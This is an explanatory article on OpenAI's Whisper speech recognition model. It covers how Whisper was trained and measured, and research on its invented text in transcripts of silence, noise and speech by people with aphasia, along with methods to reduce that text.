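# OpenAI's Whisper: open speech recognition and invented text in transcripts

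## How Whisper was built and how accurate it is

Whisper is a speech recognition model that transcribes recorded speech and can also translate speech in other languages into English text. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 21 September 2022 with its code and its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Both are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or sell the software without paying OpenAI. The release included five sizes: tiny (39 million weights), base (74 million), small (244 million), medium (769 million) and large (1.55 billion). The New York Times later reported that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for its language model GPT-4.

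The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines the transcript up with a reference that a person has checked, then counts the wrong words (substitutions), the added words (insertions) and the missing words (deletions):

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the reference

*Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, gives an example in which the speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "cat is on the big mat". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Extra words add to the number of errors but not to the number of words spoken, so the WER can exceed 100%. If a model turns a two-word remark into eight wrong words, the WER is 400%. If a recording has no speech, the WER is undefined because there are no reference words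 to divide by.

A hallucination is text in a transcript that has no basis in the audio, such as a sentence that appears where the speaker paused. Transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" is a mishearing, not a hallucination. WER counts both as errors without distinguishing between them.

### The training data

Before Whisper, developers mostly trained speech recognition on small sets of audio with carefully checked transcripts. A typical academic set held about 1,000 hours, and one project that pooled seven sets reached 5,140. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), describes training on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. This approach, called weak supervision, accepts transcripts of uneven quality. Of the total, 117,000 hours are speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts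 in the same language, and 125,000 hours are speech in other languages with English text, from which the model learned to translate. The remaining 438,000 hours or so are in English.

Many transcripts on the web were made by older speech recognition programs, and a model trained on them copies their flaws. OpenAI therefore wrote rules to detect and discard such transcripts. A transcript is unlikely to come from a person if it is all in capitals, all in lower case, or long but without commas. OpenAI also dropped pairs of audio and text that were in different languages, unless the text was English, in which case it used the pair as a translation example. After training a first model, the team looked at the sources on which it made the most errors. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were poorly aligned with it, as well as machine-made captions that the rules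 had missed, and they removed the worst sources.

Some bad pairs stayed in the training data. It contained 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh translation, more than for French or Spanish, but most of this was English audio with English captions, which the language detector had misidentified as Welsh. OpenAI has not opened the data to outside checks of this kind. The European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* entry lists the specific data sources as not fully documented or available.

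The team cut all audio into 30-second segments and paired each with its part of the transcript. They kept some segments without speech so that the model would also learn voice activity detection (VAD), which is finding the parts of a recording that contain speech. The cutting matters for invented text because, when a caption is out of sync with the sound, its words end up in a segment where nobody speaks them. Training then rewards the model for writing words that are not in that segment's audio.

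### From sound to text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. It first converts each segment into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in a 25-millisecond window across 80 frequency bands. The bands are spaced on the Mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch. The grid for each segment has 3,000 columns and 80 rows.

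This grid goes into the encoder, the part of Whisper that represents the sound. Two small layers combine neighbouring columns and halve their number to 1,500, so each column covers 20 milliseconds. The result then passes through a stack of Transformer layers, 32 of them in the large model. The Transformer is the design behind current language models. It lets every position draw on information from every other, so the sounds around a muffled syllable help to identify it.

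The decoder, which in the large model has another 32 layers, writes the text. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a control symbol. The control symbols come first and fix the job:

- A marker opens the transcript.
- The next token names the language, one of 99. If the segment has no speech, the correct token here is a special one for "no speech".
- Another token sets the task, either transcription or translation into English.
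- A further token switches timestamps off. Without it, the decoder writes a start time and an end time around each caption, in steps of 20 milliseconds.
- The text follows, and a closing marker ends it.

Whisper finds speech, identifies the language and transcribes using one stream of tokens, whereas developers used to build a separate program for each task. The decoder can also receive the text of the preceding segment as context, which helps with words that are ambiguous on their own. For a long recording, the software moves the 30-second window forward according to the timestamps the model has just written. An error in one window can therefore spoil the next, so OpenAI added several safeguards to the decoding.

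### Why the decoder can invent text

Not every speech recogniser writes in this way. In their survey Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, contrast the encoder-decoder design with an older one, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC model predicts a character for each moment of sound without regard to the characters it has predicted before. It learns little about which words go together, and developers often attach a separate language model to correct it. In an encoder-decoder model, the probability of a text Y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, given the audio X, is a product:

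P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Whisper's decoder predicts each token from the audio and all the text it has written so far. It is therefore a language model conditioned on audio, as Radford and colleagues describe it. Like any language model, it has learned which words tend to follow which.

The audio determines the next token when speech is clear, but narrows the choice very little when speech is faint or absent. The probabilities over the vocabulary still add up to one, and some token is always the most likely. Unless that token is the one for "no speech" or the closing marker, the decoder writes a word and then uses it to help predict the next. This can produce a fluent sentence based almost entirely on patterns in the training text. The same mechanism probably improves accuracy on ordinary recordings, because knowledge of language helps fill in sounds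 obscured by a cough or a bad line. Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's strength on difficult audio comes partly from its decoder, though they did not separate the decoder's contribution from the encoder's.

OpenAI encountered the problem during development. Early Whisper models tended to add speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. The models had learned to add names because many transcripts on the web label each speaker, but it is rarely possible to tell who is talking from 30 seconds of audio. The team fixed this by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on transcripts without speaker labels. The fix worked because the cause was easy to find in the data. Captions that are merely out of sync with their audio are harder to find because they look like any others.

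Radford and colleagues also acknowledged in the 2022 paper that other invented text remained. As the models grew, they confused similar-sounding words less often, but "more stubborn" errors persisted, including repeat loops, missing words at the start or end of a segment, and "complete hallucination", meaning a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio. The researchers suggested further training on high-quality transcripts, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

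### Accuracy in 2022

Most of the paper's results come from large-v2, an improved large model that OpenAI released in December 2022, not from the September version. Radford and colleagues tested it "zero-shot", meaning on test sets from which it had seen no training examples. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both models had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech audio. Whisper did better on each of thirteen other test sets, with 55.2% fewer errors on average.

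| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks (TED-LIUM) | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice, English) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI SDM1) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of the thirteen sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

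The comparison shows that a good score on one kind of audio predicts little about the score on another. However, before counting errors, OpenAI ran every transcript through a program that standardizes spelling, contractions and numbers, and the team had written this program while looking at Whisper's output. Compared with an independently written program, it made little difference on most test sets but favoured Whisper on three, including CallHome.

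Whisper also held up well in noise. The team mixed pub chatter into LibriSpeech recordings, all of which contained speech. Other models did better when the chatter was quiet, but Whisper did better once the chatter came within 10 decibels of the speech.

To compare Whisper with people, Radford and colleagues sent 25 English recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. The four that used only human transcribers had a WER a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had a WER 1.15 percentage points lower. Whisper therefore made about as many errors as a professional on these recordings, though not necessarily the same ones. The researchers describe its persistent errors as "decidedly non-human".

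Accuracy in other languages depended on the amount of training data. Across the languages in the FLEURS test set, WER halved with every 16-fold increase in a language's hours of training audio. At that rate, a language with 100 hours and a WER of 40% would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 to reach 10%. Most languages had under 1,000 hours. The fit was fairly close (a squared correlation of 0.83), though Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than expected from their hours. For English, adding data eventually made little difference. In tests with medium-sized models, going from 54,000 hours of the collection to the full 680,000 lowered the average English WER only from 10.9% to 9.9%.

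A model can have a low average word error rate (WER) even when its transcripts contain invented sentences. If a 9,000-word interview is transcribed with a WER of 5%, the transcript has 450 word errors. An invented sentence of twelve words accounts for twelve of them, or 0.13 of a percentage point, the same as leaving out "the" twelve times. A reader can usually fill in a missing "the" but can't tell from the transcript alone that a fluent sentence is false. In its current developer guide, *Transcription*, OpenAI advises developers not to rely only on WER and to track the errors that matter in their own work, such as mistakes in the names of medications.

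### Later versions of the large model

Large-v2 has the same design as the first large model, but OpenAI trained it for 2.5 times as many passes over the data. To keep the model from memorising its examples, OpenAI also hid random patches of the spectrogram, skipped random layers, and varied how words split into tokens during training.

Large-v3 followed in November 2023. OpenAI's model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists two small design changes: 128 frequency bands in the spectrogram instead of 80, and a new language token for Cantonese. The training data changed far more, to 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large-v3*, the model makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 on many languages. In 2022 OpenAI had tried to keep machine-made transcripts out of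 the training data, but they now made up four-fifths of it. Large-v3 was therefore trained to reproduce any sentences that large-v2 had invented in those transcripts and that no filter had caught.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI released large-v3-turbo, a faster version of large-v3. OpenAI cut the decoder from 32 layers to 4 and then fine-tuned the smaller model, with a minor loss of quality according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*. In *whisper large v3 turbo model*, the programmer Simon Willison noted at its release that it has 809 million weights, about half as many as large-v3, and that OpenAI said it ran eight times as fast as the large model. OpenAI kept the MIT licence.

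### Accuracy today

In March 2025 OpenAI released two newer transcription models that are not part of the Whisper family, gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller "mini" version. They are based on its language model GPT-4o, and developers use them through its API, a paid online service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025), both had a lower WER than large-v2 and large-v3 in every language tested on FLEURS. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, one of the two remedies in the 2022 paper, and wrote that it reduces hallucination, but gave no figure for the reduction. OpenAI's Jeff Harris called the models "much improved versus Whisper" on this point, also without a number, in BusinessGhana's report on the launch, *OpenAI upgrades its transcription and voice generating AI models*.

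OpenAI released GPT-Transcribe in July 2026 with a companion model for live audio, and introduced both in *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), gives results from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-Transcribe was much more accurate than whisper-1, the name under which Whisper runs in the API. On 22 languages of Common Voice, GPT-Transcribe had an error rate of 19.27%, against 40.37% for whisper-1. On recordings from real-world settings in nine languages, the rates were 8.98% and 15.21%.

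The gap is much smaller in English. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* is based on about eight hours of English audio from voice assistant requests, European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. In late November 2026, GPT-Transcribe scored 3.3%, gpt-4o-transcribe 4.0% and Whisper large-v2, by then almost four years old, 4.1%. The best commercial systems scored about 2%. Large-v3 scored between 4.1% and 10.1% depending on which company hosted it. The hosts offer the same model, so much of that spread probably comes from the software around it, such as how it splits long recordings.

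Open models from other developers have also outperformed Whisper. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) run 86 systems through the same tests. The figures below are as of March 2026. "Short" means clips of up to 30 seconds. The five other languages are German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model | Weights | English, short | English, long | Five other languages |
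|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | open | 5.42% | 9.73% | 3.83% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | closed | 5.83% | 7.32% | 2.67% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | open | 6.32% | 10.7% | 4.81% |
| Whisper large-v3 | open | 7.44% | 11.2% | 4.81% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | open | 7.83% | 11.0% | not listed |

The best open rival makes about a quarter fewer errors than large-v3 on short English clips, but it covers 14 languages where Whisper covers 99. Other models also use Whisper's encoder. Srivastav and colleagues found it in some form in 25 of the 78 open designs they counted. Open models that cover more languages are catching up too. On 1 December 2026, the French company Mistral reported in *Voxtral Transcribe 3* that its newest model beats both large-v3 and GPT-Transcribe on average across 45 FLEURS languages, though this is Mistral's own test. Neither of the two independent rankings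 counts invented text separately from other errors.

OpenAI now recommends GPT-Transcribe for new projects with recorded audio, but still directs developers to whisper-1 for word-by-word timestamps, subtitle files or translation into English.

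## Experiments with silence and noise

Researchers can separate invented text from other errors by testing a model on recordings without speech, such as silence, traffic or a barking dog. A long wrong phrase in a transcript of speech could be either a bad mishearing or an invention, but the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words the model writes are a hallucination. The usual measure is the non-speech hallucination rate, the share of these clips for which the model writes any text.

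### How the software skips silence

The safeguards that Radford and colleagues added for long recordings rely on two numbers, which the software calculates for each 30-second window:

- The average log probability is the mean of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token.
- The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip, a program that shortens repeated passages. A high ratio is a sign of looping.

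The software first transcribes each window at temperature 0. If the average log probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, it retries at 0.2 and keeps raising the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0, until the text passes both checks.

The software also reads the no-speech probability, which the model assigns to its special "no speech" token. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone did not identify silence reliably, so the software skips a window only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

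OpenAI's released code applies the same rule. A copy of the function's definition on Mintlify, a software documentation host, lists the default thresholds as 2.4, −1.0 and 0.6. Under a correction shown in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, a window counts as silent only if its text fails the log probability test; failing the compression test is not enough. SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* explains that the software skips the retries for a silent window because the no-speech probability would be the same at any temperature.

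In this made-up example, a 30-second window contains only the hum of an empty room. The model gives "no speech" a probability of 0.9 but also writes "Thanks for watching" with an average log probability of −0.3, or about 74% per token.

1. The software checks whether to retry. The average log probability is above −1, and three different words give a compression ratio well below 2.4, so it keeps the first attempt.
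2. The software checks whether to skip the window. The no-speech probability is above 0.6, but the average log probability is not below −1, so it keeps the window.

"Thanks for watching" goes into the transcript even though the model gave silence a 90% probability, because the text's average log probability is high enough for the software to keep the window. Lowering the no-speech threshold would therefore make no difference. If the average log probability had been −1.3, the software would have skipped the window. By default, the decoder also receives the phrase as context for the next window.

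OpenAI presumably combined the two numbers to protect quiet speech, since a high-probability transcript can be evidence that somebody is talking. But the model can also give a high probability to a phrase that was common in its training data. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often has a high average log probability and an unexpectedly low no-speech probability, so it passes both checks.

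The checks do help with ordinary recordings. On seven sets of long recordings, OpenAI's full set of decoding measures lowered the average WER from 11.0% to 10.0%. However, the checks are part of the software around the model, so other software may leave them out. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, offers none of these thresholds. OpenAI's own service does retry. Setting the temperature to 0 lets the service raise it automatically, according to *Create transcription*, a page of OpenAI's API reference.

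### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 clips. About 84% came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips from YouTube. Most of the others were recordings of everyday sounds, and 9,301 were pure silence or computer-generated noise. The researchers used the collections' labels to remove clips with speech, voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably show whether a song had vocals.

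Large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the clips. Of these invented texts, 24.8% were "thank you" and 10.3% were "thanks for watching". About 40,000 of the texts appeared only once. About 9% of all the invented texts involved looping, and a few were obscene or threatening.

The stock phrases suggest that captions from online videos are one cause. Large-v3 sometimes wrote "subtitles by the amara org community", which credits a group of volunteer subtitlers. People rarely read such a credit aloud, but it can appear on screen while music plays or nobody talks. Like out-of-sync captions, such credits would teach the model to write words where nobody speaks. Zolkepli also lists the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching" among the recurring inventions. This evidence is indirect, since the training data is not public.

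Clip length also made a large difference. Barański and colleagues cut 200 of the clips to fixed lengths, in some cases after joining them. The hallucination rate was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. These clips were unusually prone to hallucination, with a rate of 70.5% at their original lengths, so the differences between lengths are more informative than the rates themselves. At each length, under a third of the hallucinations matched the model's output for the original clip, so the sound alone does not determine the text. In a separate test on AudioSet clips that were all ten seconds long, the rate varied with the type of sound, from 31.4% for background sounds to 48.9% for sounds of unclear origin.

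Noise next to speech had a similar effect. The researchers took 80 recordings, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added non-speech sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one-second sounds and 44.5% of those with 30-second sounds. The rate rose noticeably once a file was longer than Whisper's 30-second window. Most of these hallucinations were loops. With pure silence instead of sounds, the overall rate was nearly as high (17.1% against 21.1%), but about two-thirds of the hallucinations included stock phrases.

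Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable, partly to reduce looping. When Barański and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to five on the same files, loops still appeared in about 15% of files, while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. A stock phrase is probable as a whole, so a wider search may be more likely to find it.

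### Which parts of the decoder are involved

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared large-v3 with Conformer-CTC-Large, a CTC model, which has no decoder that writes each word from the words before it. The test set was UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds each. Large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52%. This supports the view that the decoder causes much of the invented text, though the two models also differ in their training. Large-v3 wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of its inventions were longer than five tokens.

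Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, components that work in parallel and draw on different parts of the text written so far. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads one number at a time and measured the hallucination rate. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate to 24.10%, so these three accounted for over 75% of the hallucinations. Switching them off also raised the WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off a fourth head raised both figures.

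The researchers then put the heads back and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes over this data, the hallucination rate was 15.51%, and the WER had risen by only 0.07 percentage points on clean LibriSpeech and 0.06 on its more difficult recordings. The number of inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When the researchers retrained the whole decoder on the same data for three passes, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the WER rose to 100%, the score of a model that writes nothing.

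"Three heads" means three in each of the 32 layers, or 96 of 640. Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same UrbanSound8K clips on which they measured the final rate, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar noise. They tested speech only on audiobooks, so the loss of accuracy on conversation is unknown.

### Why the published rates differ

Barański and colleagues reported a rate of 40% for large-v3, while Wang and colleagues reported nearly 100% for the same model with the same weights. Part of the gap arises because the first study ignored punctuation and the second counted any output. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room noise, it produced some output on all of them but words on only 61.9%, because it often wrote only punctuation.

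Three studies used UrbanSound8K, which allows a closer comparison. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) counted only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech filter. Aparin and colleagues used no-speech probability and average log probability instead of text, counting a clip as a hallucination if these values would let it through the filter.

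| Study | Clips | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317, mostly 10 seconds | letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K, up to 4 seconds | any text left after the filter | 76.08% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | scores that pass the filter | 95.98% |
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any output | 99.97% |

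Clip length probably contributes too, since the lowest rate comes from a set of mostly ten-second clips. These figures can't be used to predict how often Whisper invents text in ordinary recordings, which are mostly speech. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a system under the same conditions.

### Filtering the audio or the text

The simplest remedies do not change the model. A separate VAD program removes stretches without speech before Whisper processes the audio, and a phrase filter deletes phrases that Whisper is known to invent from the transcript. Barański and colleagues compared these remedies on speech mixed with new sounds. Whisper had transcribed the same speech correctly without the added sounds, so a perfect remedy would give a WER close to 0%.

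| Remedy | Files with detected hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's optional setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD and deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The choice of VAD program matters. The zeros for deletion are less impressive than they look, because the researchers detected hallucinations by searching for loops and listed phrases, which are what the filter deletes. Other errors remained, as the WER was 17.1%.

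A phrase filter has to leave in anything that people often say, so Barański and colleagues kept common English phrases off their list, including "thank you", the most frequent invented phrase. A filter can also miss invented phrases that are not on its list. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from one set of sounds and tried it on UrbanSound8K, where it lowered the hallucination rate only from 76.08% to 75.41%.

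Voice activity detection (VAD) does not depend on the wording, but it can mistake noise for speech and speech for noise. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero VAD classified only 61% of environmental sound clips correctly. Removing real speech is the more serious error because Whisper never receives the words. *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a VAD program that failed to find speech accurately in recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. The program had probably never been adapted to such voices.

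Voice activity detection (VAD) seems to do little harm to the transcription of clear speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper that runs VAD first. It rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed them more accurately than standard Whisper did. Across three sets of non-speech clips, it lowered the average hallucination rate from about 47% to 5.24%.

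### Changing the model's activations

Several methods from 2026 alter Whisper's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a recording, without changing its weights. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified 100 features that helped predict hallucinations and shifted them away from the values associated with hallucination. With Whisper small, the share of non-speech clips that the model classified as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

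The group's later paper applied the method to large-v3. Shifting ten features in each of two encoder layers lowered the rate on 26,963 non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33%, but raised the WER from 2.11% to 3.70% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings and from 4.02% to 7.58% on its harder ones. Changing only the last encoder layer lowered the rate almost as much, to 29.03%, and raised the WERs only to 2.38% and 4.87%. The results also suggest that the decoder is not the only cause, since the encoder's activations already help predict which clips will pass the filter.

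Recognition worsened much more in Chinese than in English. With two layers changed, the character error rate, which measures errors by character instead of by word, rose from 10.54% to 66.24% on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the autoencoder, which they had not trained on Chinese speech.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed the decoder. They compared its activations on non-speech clips that produced text with those on clips that did not, and found the main directions in which the two groups differed. They then removed those directions from the activations h:

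h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here B contains the directions, four of them for large-v3, and α sets how much of them to remove. Removing them raises the no-speech probability, so the filter rejects more clips. To avoid rejecting speech, a "gated" version makes the change only when the unmodified model gives a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. This version still wrongly rejected 2.86% of clean LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 10.50% when the change was applied to every recording.

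The table gives results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K. Each study defines hallucination differently, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Method | Hallucination rate | WER on clean LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Shifting features in one layer (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
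| Shifting features in two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Gated removal of directions (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's gated method had a slightly lower average hallucination rate than WhisperX across their three sets of clips (4.09% against 5.24%). But its WER on clean LibriSpeech was more than twice as high (6.17% against 2.67%), so ordinary VAD was the better choice for clear English speech in their test.

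### Training on silence

Developers can also retrain Whisper on non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) describes adding 100 hours of such audio to the training data for a Swedish version, on the hypothesis that Whisper had been trained on too few examples of this kind. Zolkepli's September 2026 paper shows that this kind of training can also make a model leave out real speech.

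Zolkepli tested a Malay version of large-v3-turbo that Mesolitica had trained partly on non-speech audio. The Malay version wrote words for 9.3% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. Zolkepli then played both models 6,267 clips in which synthetic voices actually said Whisper's stock phrases, in 83 languages. The original transcribed 68.0% of the phrases and the Malay version 41.1%. The Malay version also wrote nothing for 58.0% of 1,440 clips in which a word or sound was repeated a known number of times. Its WER on clean LibriSpeech was 10.6%, compared with 3.5% for the original.

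Some of this damage may come from specializing in Malay, so Zolkepli ran a controlled experiment with 33 pairs of training runs on large-v3. Both runs in each pair used non-speech audio with empty transcripts and some ordinary speech, but one also used 22,845 synthetic clips of people saying the stock phrases. These clips were meant to teach the model to write "thanks for watching" only when somebody says it.

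The original large-v3 transcribed 69.8% of the spoken test phrases, while none of the 33 runs without the synthetic clips exceeded 60.2%. Adding the synthetic clips improved this score in 32 pairs of runs. In 31 pairs, it also reduced invented words on 4,421 clips of real audio without speech, most of them chosen because Whisper had already failed on them.

The model that Zolkepli rates best comes from one of the two pairs in which the run without synthetic clips invented less:

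| Model | Words on real audio without speech | Spoken phrases transcribed | WER on clean LibriSpeech | Average character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The model in the middle row looks best judged only by the non-speech rate and English WER, but it misses almost half of the spoken phrases and does far worse in other languages. The model trained with spoken phrases is a better compromise, but it still invents words on nearly half of the difficult clips and is less accurate than the original across the 58 languages.

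The experiment did not reproduce every fault of the Malay model, which wrote nothing for 58.0% of the repeated-speech clips. None of the 66 runs did so for more than 0.6% of them, so training on silence may not have caused that fault. Synthetic voices spoke both the added training phrases and the test phrases, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real speakers.

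## An audit of 13,140 clips of real speech

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often Whisper invents text when transcribing people talking, which the tests with silence and noise do not measure. It tested the Whisper service that OpenAI offered developers in spring 2023. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves in speech.

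### How the researchers found invented text

The audit covered nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people in the United States, who talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. The recordings and the human transcripts used for comparison came from AphasiaBank. The archive allows only research use of its recordings, so OpenAI probably had not trained Whisper on them.

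The team ran every clip through the service twice, once in April 2023 and once on 3 May. They set the language to English and left the other settings unchanged. A program compared the two transcripts of each clip, on the assumption that Whisper's transcription of real speech usually stays the same between runs, while invented text usually changes. It selected clips whose transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked the selection by hand.

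In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts begin "Take the bread and add butter", which gets two words wrong but resembles the audio. The April transcript then adds "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript adds an instruction to take some sticks and "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat". The opening is a mishearing, and the added endings are hallucinations. The April transcript has a WER of 183%, because it contains two substitutions and nine insertions against six spoken words.

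### What Whisper added

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. Some clips produced hallucinations in one run and some in both, so 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or about 1.2%, were hallucinated. That is roughly four per hour of audio.

The two totals also imply that 125 clips failed in both runs and 62 in only one (2 × 125 + 62 = 312), so a clip that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. Something in these recordings repeatedly led Whisper to invent text, though the invented words changed between runs.

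Koenecke and colleagues sorted the harmful inventions into three classes:

| Class | Share of hallucinated transcripts | What the speaker described | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | a boy about to take an umbrella | "he killed a number of people" |
| False associations: invented names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | a rescuer on the way | a worker who "sustained critical shock" |
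| False authority: video hosts' phrases, thanks to viewers, web links | 8% | a ball landing in a father's lap | a link to the US disaster agency's website |

Of the 312 transcripts, 38% had at least one of these, or about one in 220 of all transcripts in the audit. One clip produced inventions in two classes. The speaker describes a girl asking her father to fetch a cat from a tree. One transcript adds "The others sat next to her and fondled her" and another adds "That's my daughter".

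These percentages describe only the text, because nobody had relied on the transcripts. Any harm would depend on who read the text and how they used it. Most people would probably recognise "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella as a mistake, but they could believe an invented illness in a patient's notes. Many of the other 62% were loops or rewordings, such as a second sentence about Cinderella's dress, which can leave the meaning mostly intact.

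The count of 187 is probably too low. If Whisper invented the same words in both runs, the program found no difference and skipped the clip. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" are the most likely to recur word for word, so the audit may especially undercount false authority. The team also left out transcripts in other languages, which Whisper sometimes wrote despite the English setting, because checking them would have taken more resources.

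### Pauses and aphasia

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to the hallucinations, since people with aphasia often stop to search for words. A voice activity detection (VAD) program found no voice in 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, the average share without voice was only slightly higher in clips with hallucinations than in the rest. It was 42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the control group.

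The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a hallucination when the others stay the same. The odds were higher for clips with more words or a larger share of audio without voice. Aphasia itself was not significant at the 5% level, which suggests that pauses may account for the gap between the groups.

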